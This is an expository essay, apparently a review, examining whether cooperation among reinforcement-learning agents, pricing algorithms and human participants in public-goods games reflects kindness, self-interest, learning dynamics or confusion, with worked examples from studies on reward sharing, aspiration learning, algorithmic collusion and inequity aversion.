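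A further test showed that the order of past actions matters. Agents that saw their last eight actions did about as well as those that saw only one, but when the researchers shuffled the eight, success fell almost to zero. The information that made the difference was about the agent's own behavior and added nothing new about its partner's needs or past actions.

The researchers also retrained the successful kind of agent with part of the reward removed. Without the collective reward, leaving only the 0.5 for an agent's own door, the agents never opened both doors. With only the collective reward, they sometimes succeeded, but much less often. So the agents learned to give the key away only when they got something for it. The researchers also tried giving an agent 1 point for dropping the key after opening its door, and joint success rose faster. Penalizing agents for holding on to the key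 backfired, because they seemed to avoid the key altogether.

Malenfant and Richards reduced the variation in success by adding a "self-correction" term to each learning update, computed from the agent's own policy and the collective part of its reward. When they reversed the term's sign, the agents competed for the key and avoided dropping it. The two groups differed only in the sign of this term, though someone watching them might call one generous and the other selfish.

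### Agents that are bad at being selfish

Nguyen, Malenfant and Richards (2025) did call their agents selfish in a related task, described in *Emergent Reciprocity Through Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They placed four agents in a world with a different kind of berry in each quarter. At the end, each agent received a reward that grew exponentially with the number of kinds it had collected, minus a small penalty for each step. Agents could leave berries at the center for others to pick up, but after 7,000 episodes of training, they mostly stayed in their own quarter and kept their berries.

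Nguyen and colleagues describe this as selfish resource collection, but they also report that the policies were suboptimal for the individual agents. A capable selfish agent would have looked for the other kinds of berry. The agents dropped berries more often early in training, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as initial cooperative behavior. But agents act more or less at random at that stage, and dropping a berry is one of the available actions.

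### When a greedy player should share

An agent loses nothing by dropping a key, but sharing can benefit the sharer even when it involves an immediate loss. *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing* (Mazzolini and Celani, 2019) studies a game based on vampire bats, which often share blood with unrelated bats that failed to feed. A bat fails to feed on about 18% of nights and can starve after two such nights in a row.

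In each round of the game, one of two players is chosen at random to gather food. A healthy player gathers 1 unit, and an exhausted player gathers nothing. The gatherer then either splits the food equally or keeps a larger share, (1 + δ)/2, where δ is between 0 and 1. A player that receives less than half a unit is exhausted in the next round. Both players are greedy, meaning each tries to maximize only its own discounted total of food.

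Suppose both players are equally likely to gather, and the selfish option is to keep everything (δ = 1). Keeping everything brings an extra 1/2 now. But there is a 50% chance that the other player, now exhausted, has to gather next. It will find nothing, which leaves both players exhausted for good. If they would otherwise have gone on sharing, the gatherer has put at risk a future income of 1/2 per round, which is worth 1/(2(1 − γ)) from the next round on. Sharing is therefore better when

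γ · 1/2 · 1/(2(1 − γ)) > 1/2

This holds when γ is above 2/3. If we read γ as the chance that the game continues after each round, the players need to expect more than three rounds.

A player may also get the most food by sharing equally with a partner that doesn't do the same. Suppose the first player gathers in 90% of rounds, the selfish option is to keep three quarters of the food, and γ = 0.7. By Mazzolini and Celani's formula, the first player should then keep three quarters whenever it gathers, and the second should split its food equally. The second player gets most of its food from the first, so it gets as much as it can by keeping the first one healthy, even though its equal split may look self-sacrificing.

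A player no longer benefits from sharing if food is so scarce that half of it can't keep a player healthy, or so plentiful that the partner stays healthy on the smaller portion. Plentiful food had the opposite effect on cooperation in Gathering, where it removed the reason to tag a rival.

Mazzolini and Celani then weakened the link between food and health by sometimes setting a player's health at random, regardless of what it had eaten. The more often they did so, the more patient players had to be for generosity to be the best strategy. When health was always random, selfishness was always the best strategy. This is strong evidence that generosity was optimal because it kept a future provider healthy. The players don't remember what their partners did in earlier rounds, so their sharing isn't reciprocity either.

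Mazzolini and Celani got these results by solving equations and trained no agents, so a learner might not find the generous strategy. When the players are equal and δ = 1, mutual selfishness is also stable, because a player gains nothing by feeding a partner that will never share. Mazzolini and Celani assume that players reach whichever stable outcome gives them more. Two learners that started out keeping everything might never reach the better outcome, and an observer could mistake their failure to coordinate for greed.

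### How much of its reward can an agent keep?

The bat game has only four states, so its best strategies can be worked out exactly. Cleanup is far too complex for that, so researchers need another way to measure how strongly its payoffs discourage cooperation. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure for matrix games. It uses the same reward sharing as their Cleanup experiment, with each player keeping a share s of its own reward. The self-interest level, s\*, is the largest s at which cooperating is still each player's best choice, whatever the others do.

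In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a player that defects gains 1 and costs its co-player 3, whichever move the co-player makes. With reward sharing, defecting changes the player's own reward by

s − 3(1 − s)

This is negative when s is below 3/4, so the self-interest level is 3/4. If players keep more than that, defecting pays.

A high level means players need only a small stake in each other's success. The level can't fall below 1/n in a dilemma with n players, because at s = 1/n each player receives an equal share of the group's total and does best by maximizing that total. The level tends to fall as groups grow. In a three-player version where defecting still gains the defector 1 and reduces the payoff of each of the other two by 1.5, the level is 3/5.

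The level doesn't show why players would defect. It is 2/3 in both Chicken and Stag Hunt, although players would defect out of greed in Chicken and out of fear in Stag Hunt. In Stag Hunt, a player gives up nothing by cooperating with a cooperator, so a level below 1 doesn't show that agents who cooperate are making a sacrifice.

### Estimating the level by training

In 2025, Willis and colleagues estimated the level for games on a grid by training agents with different values of s. To test whether the payoffs were preventing cooperation, they tried to rule out lack of skill as a cause. They began with a single agent, which could learn the game without rivals, and added others one at a time until there were seven. In Clean Up, they started from a policy that could already clean and pick apples.

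Up to this point, each agent learned only from its own reward. The researchers then introduced reward sharing and lowered s step by step. Starting with selfish policies was deliberate, because if sharing can pull agents out of a selfish outcome, it is likely to work from easier starting points too. These were the average total rewards across five training runs:

| Share kept, s | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
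|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

They estimated the level as the largest s at which the group did not do significantly worse than at the best s. It was between 0.29 and 0.33 for Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 for Clean Up. At the lower ends of these ranges, an apple collected by a co-player adds about two fifths as much to an agent's reward in Commons Harvest as one the agent collects itself, and half as much in Clean Up. So in both games, agents needed a substantial stake in each other's rewards before they reliably cooperated.

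The estimates are rough. For Clean Up, the result at 0.29 was worse than the best result (p = 0.06), which counted as significant because the researchers had set their cutoff at 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, the estimate would have moved up to the next range. When the researchers started with agents that had only ever played alone, the groups learned to cooperate even with s slightly above the estimated range, though more slowly. The method therefore measures what it takes for a particular kind of learner to get out of a selfish outcome, which depends on the learner's earlier training as well as the game.

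In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents left enough apples to regrow in all five runs, although each agent was rewarded only for its own apples. Groups of five or more stripped the patches. In a small group, each agent bears a larger share of the loss when apples stop growing back, so a self-interested agent has more reason to leave some. Someone who saw only the groups of four might have concluded that the agents cared about the group.

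Agents still struggled to coordinate when they shared rewards. Even when all seven received equal shares of the total, they collected fewer apples in Commons Harvest than a single agent playing alone. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh followed the policy it had learned alone. Selfishness can't explain these poor results, because each agent could increase its own reward only by increasing the group's.

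### Mushrooms that were not a dilemma

Willis and colleagues also tested Externality Mushrooms, a game for five agents whose design suggests a conflict between selfish and prosocial behavior. A red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2 points split equally among all five agents, so the eater gets 0.4. A blue one gives 3 points to the other four agents and nothing to the eater. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same color grow. Willis and colleagues say red mushrooms represent self-interest, green ones prosocial behavior and blue ones altruism.

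The total reward fell slightly as agents shared more of their rewards, whereas in a social dilemma sharing should have helped the group. In groups that mixed agents that tended to eat green mushrooms with agents that mostly ate red ones, an agent was generally better off as one of the green-eaters. An agent that eats a green mushroom gets less at first, but more green mushrooms then grow, and it receives 0.4 points each time a co-player eats one. Eating green mushrooms is therefore the best strategy even for an agent that cares only about its own reward.

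Agents that trained in the five-player game from the start didn't learn this. The benefit of eating a green mushroom arrives many steps later, through what other agents eat, and the learning algorithm didn't link that benefit to the earlier action. These agents ate almost nothing but red mushrooms and earned less than they could have. They looked selfish because they hadn't learned what was in their own interest.

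The agents that did eat green mushrooms had started in smaller groups. A green mushroom is worth 2 points to an agent playing alone, twice as much as a red one. With two players, it is worth 1 point to the eater, the same as a red one. This training history is enough to explain the agents' "prosocial" diet, because they learned to eat green mushrooms when doing so brought an immediate reward and kept doing it in larger groups, where most of the benefit came later.

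Agents can also look self-sacrificing because they are mistaken about the payoffs. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) reports a simulation in which the instructions given to the language model Claude described a commons dilemma, but what one agent took had no effect on the others. The agents still took as little as possible to protect a shared resource that was not at risk, and let themselves become insolvent.

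## Can trial-and-error learning produce cooperation without regard for others?

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a player earns more in any single round by defecting, whatever the other player does. Yet two learners that track only their own payoffs can end up cooperating round after round. The simplest such learner doesn't observe its partner's moves.

### Repeating whatever paid enough

Aspiration learning is a model of trial and error that goes back to work by Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller in the 1950s. The learner has an aspiration level A, the payoff that counts as good enough. It becomes more likely to repeat its last move after a payoff above A and more likely to switch after a payoff below A.

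Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, use this rule in a game that pays 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting against a cooperator and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Suppose that A = 2 and that two learners follow the rule in its most extreme form, always repeating after a good payoff and always switching after a bad one. In round 2, the first learner defects by mistake:

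| Round | First learner | Second learner | Payoffs | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Both repeat |
| 2 | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5, 0 | First repeats, second switches |
| 3 | Defects | Defects | 1, 1 | Both switch |
| 4 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3, 3 | Both repeat |

The second learner defected in round 3 only because 0 is less than 2, and it would have done the same if an accounting error had produced the 0. An observer might still describe the sequence as a betrayal, a retaliation and a reconciliation. Both learners are cooperating by the third round, whatever moves they begin with. Game theorists call the learners' rule win-stay, lose-shift.

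The outcome depends on the aspiration level. If A = 0.5, a payoff of 1 is good enough, so both learners keep defecting from round 3 on. Cooperation returns only if both make a mistake in the same round. The lower aspiration level leads to less cooperation here, although the learners have no attitude toward their partners at either level.

Ezaki and colleagues use a gradual form of the rule. The learner cooperates with probability p, and a payoff r produces a stimulus between −1 and 1:

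s = tanh[β(r − A)]

The parameter β sets how sensitive the learner is to the gap between payoff and aspiration. After the learner has cooperated, the updates are:

- p ← p + (1 − p)s if s is positive or zero
- p ← p + ps if s is negative

After it defects, the same steps apply to the probability of defecting, 1 − p. If p = 0.5, A = 2 and β = 0.4, mutual cooperation gives s = 0.38 and raises p to 0.69. Mutual defection also raises p to 0.69, because a bad payoff from defecting makes cooperating more likely. Cooperating with a defector lowers p to 0.17, and defecting against a cooperator lowers it to 0.08.

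### Luck that favors cooperation

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied learners that do observe what both they and their partners did in the last round. Much like a Q-learner, each agent estimates the return from each move after each of the four possible outcomes of that round. In one version of their game, each player receives 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 1.5 for defecting against a cooperator and −0.2 for cooperating with a defector.

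If the agents rarely explore, only three strategies are stable when both players use them. One is to always defect. Another, grim trigger, cooperates only after mutual cooperation, so a single random move can end cooperation for a long time. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, which here means cooperating after any round in which both players made the same move. Only this third strategy supports cooperation robustly.

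Under win-stay, lose-shift, cooperating is in each player's own interest if the discount factor γ is above 0.5. A player that defects gains 0.5 at once but loses 1 in the next round, when both players defect. Exploration raises the threshold. By Barfuss and Meylahn's formula, γ has to exceed 0.60 if agents pick a move at random 10% of the time, and 0.93 if they do so 30% of the time.

Always defecting is also stable, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which strategy two agents will learn. To test the effect of chance, Barfuss and Meylahn first removed it by basing each update on exact averages instead of the outcomes the agents experienced. Even with the best settings, agents learned win-stay, lose-shift from only 40–50% of random starting points. When agents instead learned from batches of a few thousand rounds, whose contents varied by chance, more than 80% of pairs ended up with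 win-stay, lose-shift.

An agent learning from a limited batch can overestimate or underestimate how good a move is. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that such errors dislodge agents from the other two strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift, though they don't have a formal theory of the effect. In their simulations, the share of pairs using each of the other strategies first rose and then fell, while the share using win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. Agents that updated after every round needed about a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, and agents that learned from batches needed about 100,000. A researcher who stopped earlier might have concluded that such agents don't cooperate.

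The agents learned from their own payoffs with or without the luck, so greater concern for the partner can't explain why they cooperated more.

### High prices and the punishment test

Two firms that sell similar products face the same kind of dilemma. Both earn more if both keep prices high, but each can win customers by undercutting the other. When pricing algorithms keep prices high, people usually call it "collusion" rather than "kindness", but either word can imply more about the algorithms than we can infer from the prices.

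In the best-known experiment, from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), two Q-learning algorithms repeatedly chose among 15 prices, each observing both previous prices. They settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other for one period, the other lowered its price, and both prices then returned to their earlier level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned a scheme of reward and punishment that made undercutting unprofitable.

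Other economists attribute high prices to how the algorithms learn. An ordinary Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it charged. John Asker and colleagues found that algorithms that give no weight to future profits set competitive prices if they also update their estimates for the prices they could have charged. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, likewise trace high prices to poor exploration.

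Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe how this can happen without punishment. When two similar learners explore little, they make the same move at the same time too often. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each then mostly compares the 3 it gets when both cooperate with the 1 it gets when both defect, and rarely sees the 5 it could get by defecting alone, so it overestimates the value of cooperating. For one set of payoffs, agents are sure to learn mutual defection only if they move at random at least about 70% of the time, whereas most studies use 10% or less. Banchio and Mantegazza still call the result collusion because its outcomes look just like those of a market where firms punish each other.

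*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment by Calvano and colleagues with 1,024 pairs of algorithms. On average, prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Forcing one algorithm to undercut the other also had the same effect as in the original experiment. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and in 98% of pairs both prices returned to their earlier pattern, usually within a few periods.

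They had switched learning off before forcing the undercut, and they kept it off for several other tests:

- **Forcing a price increase.** The rival's price fell in 960 pairs, as it had after an undercut. Epivent and Lambin had already reported this effect.
- **Changing the partner.** When algorithms from different training runs played each other, the price premium over the competitive level shrank by 80%.
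- **Supplying a real punisher.** Against a program that would cooperate until undercut and then charge the competitive price forever, 77% of the algorithms undercut it within four periods.
- **Looking for a better deviation.** The one-period undercut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But the best possible plan for exploiting the partner would have raised an algorithm's discounted profit by 17.5% on average.

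The return to high prices has a simpler explanation than punishment. After learning stops, the last two prices fully determine the next two, and there are only 225 combinations. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 combinations led to the same price or repeating cycle of prices, so prices in those pairs had to return after any disturbance.

The profitable deviation is stronger evidence against punishment than the other results, because a threat doesn't fully deter if a better plan is still available. A rule that enforces a price may respond to increases as well as cuts, and two firms could have a punishment system that works only between them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that the response deters simple undercutting. They argue that prices stay high because the algorithms explore less and less as training goes on and never try the deviations that would be profitable. In five pairs trained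 until their behavior was stable, as in the original experiment, the best deviation was still profitable, though the average gain fell to 10.4%.

Most of the pricing algorithms could have done better by defecting in the right way, whereas Barfuss and Meylahn's agents cooperated through a strategy that was in each player's interest. An observer who saw only steady cooperation couldn't tell these cases apart. The pricing results come from algorithms that store a separate estimate for each situation, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso leave open whether neural networks learn real punishment.

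### Moody cooperation in people

People in repeated dilemmas are often more likely to cooperate after many members of their group have done so. Researchers call this conditional cooperation and commonly attribute it to fairness or reciprocity. In some experiments on networks, people show a "moody" variant, in which they respond to their neighbors' cooperation only if they themselves cooperated in the last round.

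Ezaki and colleagues reproduced both patterns with aspiration learners, which had no information about what others had done. They placed 100 learners on a grid. In each round, a learner made the same move against all four neighbors and received the average payoff. If a fraction f of the neighbors cooperates, a cooperator gets 3f and a defector gets 1 + 4f.

Setting A = 0.5 produces the moody pattern. A cooperator gets 0, which is below A, if none of its neighbors cooperates, and 3 if all of them do. With β = 0.4, its probability of cooperating changes from p = 0.5 to 0.40 after no neighbors cooperate, 0.69 after two do and 0.88 after all four do. A defector always gets at least 1, which is above A, so it becomes more likely to defect again whatever its neighbors did.

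The simulations gave the same pattern on other networks, in a game with graded contributions, and when up to half of the players always defected. But the pattern required an aspiration level (A) between about 0 and 1. It disappeared at A = 2, the level that quickly restored cooperation in the two-player example. Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) later tested the learning account in experiments with human players, in *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*.

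The simulations show that moody cooperation doesn't require a sense of fairness, or even any knowledge of what others did. But people who care about fairness might behave the same way, so the simulations don't rule out that motive. To distinguish between these explanations, economists have changed who benefits.

### Kindness or confusion?

In Andreoni (1995), *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, students played in groups of five and received 60 tokens in each of ten rounds. A student earned 1 cent for each token they kept, and each token they put in a common pool earned all five members half a cent. Contributing a token therefore cost the student half a cent and gave the other four 2 cents in total. A student who cared only about money should have contributed nothing, so any mistake would have looked like generosity.

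Andreoni tried to remove the reasons for kindness while keeping the opportunity for confusion. In one condition, students received money according to how their earnings ranked within the group, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Contributing nothing was still the best choice, but contributions could no longer increase the group's total pay. Because telling students their rank might itself change their behavior, students in another condition saw their ranks but received their ordinary earnings. Each condition had 40 students, and the computer formed new groups every round. These are the average shares of tokens that they contributed:

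| Condition | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 56% | 27% | 44% |
| Ranks shown, ordinary pay | 46% | 9% | 23% |
| Pay by rank | 33% | 5% | 13% |

Andreoni counted how many students contributed anything. He classified those who still contributed when paid by rank as confused, and the additional contributors in the condition with ranks and ordinary pay as kind. The ordinary game had still more contributors, who could have been either. Kindness accounted for between 43% and 67% of cooperation, which Andreoni summarized as about half.

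The method can misclassify people. One student who was paid by rank contributed everything in later rounds to "give others a chance", and was counted as confused. The estimate also depends on counting people rather than tokens. By the same comparison, only a little over a fifth of the tokens contributed in the ordinary game were clearly given out of kindness.

Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperation in the first round and 14% in the last. Total cooperation stayed fairly stable in the early rounds while confusion fell, so Andreoni suggested that some students came to understand the game, tried to be kind, and gave up when others didn't reciprocate.

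### Giving to computers

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, removed the beneficiaries more directly. Some participants played with three other people, and others with three computer players whose contributions were fixed in advance. Participants knew which they were playing with, and contributed 52.8% of their tokens with people and 28.6% with computers. By this measure, confusion explained about 54% of the contributions in the human groups.

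Contributions to the computers fell from 46% to 14% over ten rounds, while contributions to people fell only from 62% to 51%. If the two groups were equally confused, players coming to understand the game is enough to explain the whole decline in contributions to people, without assuming that kind players gave less out of frustration.

The difference between the two conditions could reflect self-interest as well as kindness. The human groups stayed together for all ten rounds, so a self-interested player might have contributed early to encourage others to contribute later. The computers' contributions were fixed, so contributing early could not raise them. *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior* reports that some participants in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma experiment said afterward that they thought they could influence a human partner but not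 a computer.

Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, avoided this problem by using one-shot games. They asked 845 people how much of 20 units they would contribute for each possible average contribution by their three groupmates. Everyone answered once for human groupmates and once for computers. The researchers told participants that the computers would contribute at random and that playing with them would affect only the participant's own earnings.

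With human groupmates, 76% of participants were conditional cooperators, contributing more when their groupmates contributed more, compared with 69% with computers. Participants contributed an average of 6.8 units with people and 6.0 with computers. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people and gave computers nothing, which is what Burton-Chellew and colleagues would expect from someone who understood the game and cared about fairness. That criterion is strict because it excludes anyone who gave computers even a little, but the small difference between the averages doesn't depend on it.

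Another control hides the social situation from participants. Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, describe earlier experiments in which people put virtual coins into a "black box" and received an uncertain return, without knowing that they were playing a public-goods game with each other. Contributions began at about 40–50% and fell to about 15% by round 16, much as they did when people knew what they were playing.

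In their new experiment, the hidden partners were computers that contributed at random. The income-maximizing choice was always to contribute nothing, but some versions made this harder to learn:

| Group size | Return per coin contributed | Contribution in round 16, out of 20 | Contribution in round 40, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 4.7 | Not tested |
| 3 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 9.7 | 5.4 |

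With a return of 0.8, each coin contributed costs a player only 0.2 coins, so the loss is easy to miss. In a group of 12, the other players' random contributions obscure the loss. Contributing all 20 coins costs a player 12, but income from the others has a standard deviation of about 8 coins, compared with 3.4 in a group of three with the same return. In both difficult versions, people were still contributing about half of their coins after 16 rounds. They didn't know they had groupmates, so they could not have been trying to help them. They kept contributing because they were learning slowly, and slow learning may sometimes also explain stable cooperation among artificial agents.

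### The case for social preferences

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, defend the usual interpretation. They modified and repeated an experiment from Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, which had found that people who misunderstood the game cooperated more. In the new version, participants had to answer every question in a quiz about the game correctly before starting. By the researchers' measure, only 2.5% to 4% then misunderstood it. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that people who contribute to computers may mainly be following social norms, and that contributions to other people reveal social preferences.

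Critics dispute the measure. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that in the second study, 74% of participants passed the quiz and then got the original experiment's comprehension question wrong. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object that no comparison group received the older, shorter instructions, so the experiment can't show that better instructions reduced confusion.

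Other evidence favors the defenders. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies would maximize their own income and the group's. This did not significantly change contributions, although anyone contributing only by mistake should have stopped. But Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, found that contributions by 616 participants fell more when people saw their own payoffs. Seeing what their groupmates had done made little or no difference, which is hard to explain if contributions fall because people are disappointed in others.

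One weakness of the computer control is that people may treat a computer as if it were a person. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, participants who knew nothing about how the computer worked cooperated with it about as often as with a human. They defected 16% more against a roulette wheel than against a human. People may therefore give to a computer out of social habit rather than because they misunderstand the payoffs. Burton-Chellew and colleagues reply that if so, such habits may also affect behavior toward strangers in a laboratory, so contributions still wouldn't reliably measure concern for others.

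In the experiments, people contribute substantial amounts even when nobody else in the game can benefit, so contributions alone are a poor measure of kindness. The experiments don't settle how much of people's cooperation is motivated by kindness.

### A control for artificial agents

Researchers could use the same kind of control in Cleanup. Suppose an agent cleans the river while its co-players eat most of the apples. The researchers could remove the co-players and have the game delete apples at the rate the co-players ate them. The agent's supply would stay about the same, but nobody else would gain from its work. If new agents learned to clean just as much under these conditions, researchers could explain how the original agent learned to clean without appealing to benefits to others.

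The control has to change as little else as possible. If the original co-players cleaned more when the agent cleaned, removing them would also remove a selfish reason to clean. The fixed computer players in Houser and Kurzban's experiment likewise removed a selfish reason to cooperate. The researchers could keep the incentive to clean by having the game remove extra waste whenever the agent cleans.

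## What do inequity-averse agents show about fairness?

The learners in the previous section tracked only their own payoffs. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest and, in some conditions, reduced an agent's subjective reward whenever it was ahead of its co-players or behind them. The reduction followed a formula that economists had developed to describe fairness in people. Some groups trained this way did far better than groups of agents trained on their own rewards alone.

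### A formula for disliking inequality

The formula comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, who wanted to explain why people share in some experiments and act selfishly in others. A player with payoff r_i, in a group of N players, has the utility

U_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Both sums run over the co-players j. The α term lowers the player's utility when others have more, and the β term lowers it when others have less. Hughes and colleagues describe the two terms as simplified models of envy and guilt.

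In a two-player game, someone who is ahead and gives the other player a dollar loses 1 but narrows the gap by 2, so giving raises their utility if β is above 0.5. If β were above 1, they would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this so implausible that they require β to be below 1. Someone who is behind will pay a dollar to reduce the other player's payoff by k dollars if α(k − 1) is above 1, which means k must be above 1.25 when α = 4. Fehr and Schmidt also assume that α is at least as large as β, since people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead.

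The formula gives no weight to a co-player's welfare as such. A player who is behind gains utility when a co-player loses money, even if nobody receives it. The same preference can therefore make a player generous or destructive, depending on who is ahead.

### Comparing apples eaten at different times

The original formula compares final payoffs, but agents in a grid world eat their apples at different moments. If they compared rewards step by step, two agents that ate equally often would keep switching between being ahead and being behind. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a running total that fades over time:

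e_i ← γλ e_i + r_i

Here γ is the discount factor, and λ is a second setting that makes the total fade faster when it is lower. The subjective reward at each step is then

u_i = r_i − α/(N − 1) Σ max(e_j − e_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(e_i − e_j, 0)

The agents can also observe every player's running total. The researchers tried a range of parameter values and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

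Even a β of 0.05 can cancel the reward for an apple, because the agent is penalized for the same apple at many steps. Suppose that γλ = 0.95 and that an agent stays ahead of all four co-players. Eating an apple earns it 1 point immediately. The apple's contribution to the agent's running total starts at 1, then falls to 0.95 at the next step, 0.90 at the one after, and so on. These contributions sum to 20, so at β = 0.05 the penalties add up to 1 point (ignoring discounting), which equals the reward. By the same arithmetic, an agent that is behind a co-player eventually loses 5/4 × 20 = 25 points for each apple that co-player eats.

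### Were the games really dilemmas?

Before testing the formula, Hughes and colleagues used Schelling diagrams to confirm that both games are social dilemmas. They produced the cooperators and defectors for these diagrams mostly by restricting what agents could do. In Cleanup, they also added a small group reward when training the agents that could clean, because these agents might otherwise leave the cleaning to others.

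The cleaners in the Cleanup diagram received a group reward, which is itself a social preference, so they had not learned to clean for their own apples. The diagram is still good evidence that an agent earns more by leaving the cleaning to others, as long as enough of them clean. But it may overstate how much a cleaner gives up, because agents that receive a group reward may clean more than a self-interested agent would.

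In both games, the benefit of defecting also comes before the harm, which matters for learning. In Harvest, an apple grows back in an empty spot with a probability of 0.05 per step (an average wait of 20 steps) if at least three apples remain nearby, but only 0.005 (200 steps) if one remains. An agent that strips a patch gets its apples immediately, and the shortage follows much later.

### Different terms for different games

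Agents trained only on the environment reward failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game. These were the effects of adding each term:

| Added term | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Aversion to being ahead (β) | Large improvement | Small improvement when all five agents had it |
| Aversion to being behind (α) | No improvement in cooperation | Large improvement, even when only one agent had it |

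In the successful Cleanup groups, all five agents were averse to being ahead, and two of them consistently removed large amounts of waste. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the agents quickly discover that cleaning reduces the penalty for being ahead, because it creates apples for others to eat. In Harvest, the penalty is a much noisier signal, because whether an agent is ahead at a given moment depends on where the apples happen to be, and this changes quickly.

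The β term also promotes cooperation only if enough agents have it. An agent surrounded by selfish co-players is seldom ahead of them, so it seldom incurs the penalty, and if it does clean, the others eat the apples. Hughes and colleagues call their "guilty" agents quite exploitable, and report that such agents must make up a large part of the group to have this effect.

The paper also gives a theoretical argument for the β term. Suppose that in the short run each defector in a large group gets d and each cooperator gets c, which is less. If x of the N players cooperate, the β term reduces a defector's payoff to

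d − β(d − c)x/N

Cooperating is then better in the short run if βx/N is above 1. This explains why several agents have to cooperate before the term can sustain cooperation. But x/N is never more than 1, so β would have to be above 1. Fehr and Schmidt rule that out, and it is more than 20 times the value used in the experiments. The fading totals probably make up the difference, since they multiply the penalty for each apple by 20 in the example above.

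Aversion to being behind works through punishment. In Harvest, an agent with the α term learned to fine co-players that took too many apples. A fined agent can avoid the beam by staying away from the contested apples, which is what the group needs. In Cleanup, a fine may discourage an agent from eating apples, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

The success of a single punisher in Harvest makes it hard to call the group fair. The other four agents had no inequity terms in their training reward, and they held back because taking too much led to fines. All five shared the field sustainably, but only one had a social preference.

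### What a punisher gets for a fine

Economists often call it altruistic punishment when someone pays to punish a free rider and the rest of the group benefits. The fining agent in Harvest doesn't fit this description once we consider its subjective reward, though it seems to because it gives up 1 point to take 50 from its target and the apples last longer as a result.

Suppose an agent with α = 5 and β = 0.05 is 20 points behind one rival and level with the other three agents. The gap costs it

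5/4 × 20 = 25 points per step

The agent then fines the rival. The fine is an environment reward, so it enters the running totals. The rival's total falls by 50 and the agent's by 1, which puts the agent 29 points ahead. The penalty for that lead is 0.05/4 × 29 = 0.36 points per step. The agent is now also 1 point behind each of the other three, which adds 3.75. By giving up 1 point, the agent has cut its penalty from 25 points per step to about 4, starting in the step when the fine lands.

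So this punishment lowers the punisher's environment reward at first but greatly raises its subjective reward. Its environment reward could even rise overall if it later eats enough of the apples that its fines preserved. To call the punishment behaviorally altruistic, researchers would have to compare the punisher's own return with what it would have earned without fining anyone.

Firing the beam lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and the other player's by 50. In a single two-player comparison, an agent that is far enough behind therefore gains by firing whenever α is above 1/49, or about 0.02. Almost any aversion to being behind is enough, so firing shows little about how strong that aversion is.

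The group loses a lot of reward to this policing, because each fine removes as much as 51 apples provide. Hughes and colleagues call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient and compare it with laboratory experiments in which punishment also cancels much of what people gain.

The α term also does not depend on how a rival got ahead. It lowers the punisher's reward by the same amount whether the rival harmlessly ate 20 apples from a dense patch or got them by stripping a sparse patch bare. If the punisher mostly fines agents that overharvest, it does so because those agents tend to be ahead.

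### Delaying the signal

Hughes and colleagues suspected that the added terms work partly by giving agents earlier feedback. An agent that strips a patch has trouble connecting its action with a shortage 200 steps later, but the inequity penalty arrives while it is still eating. The researchers describe inequity aversion as an "early warning system".

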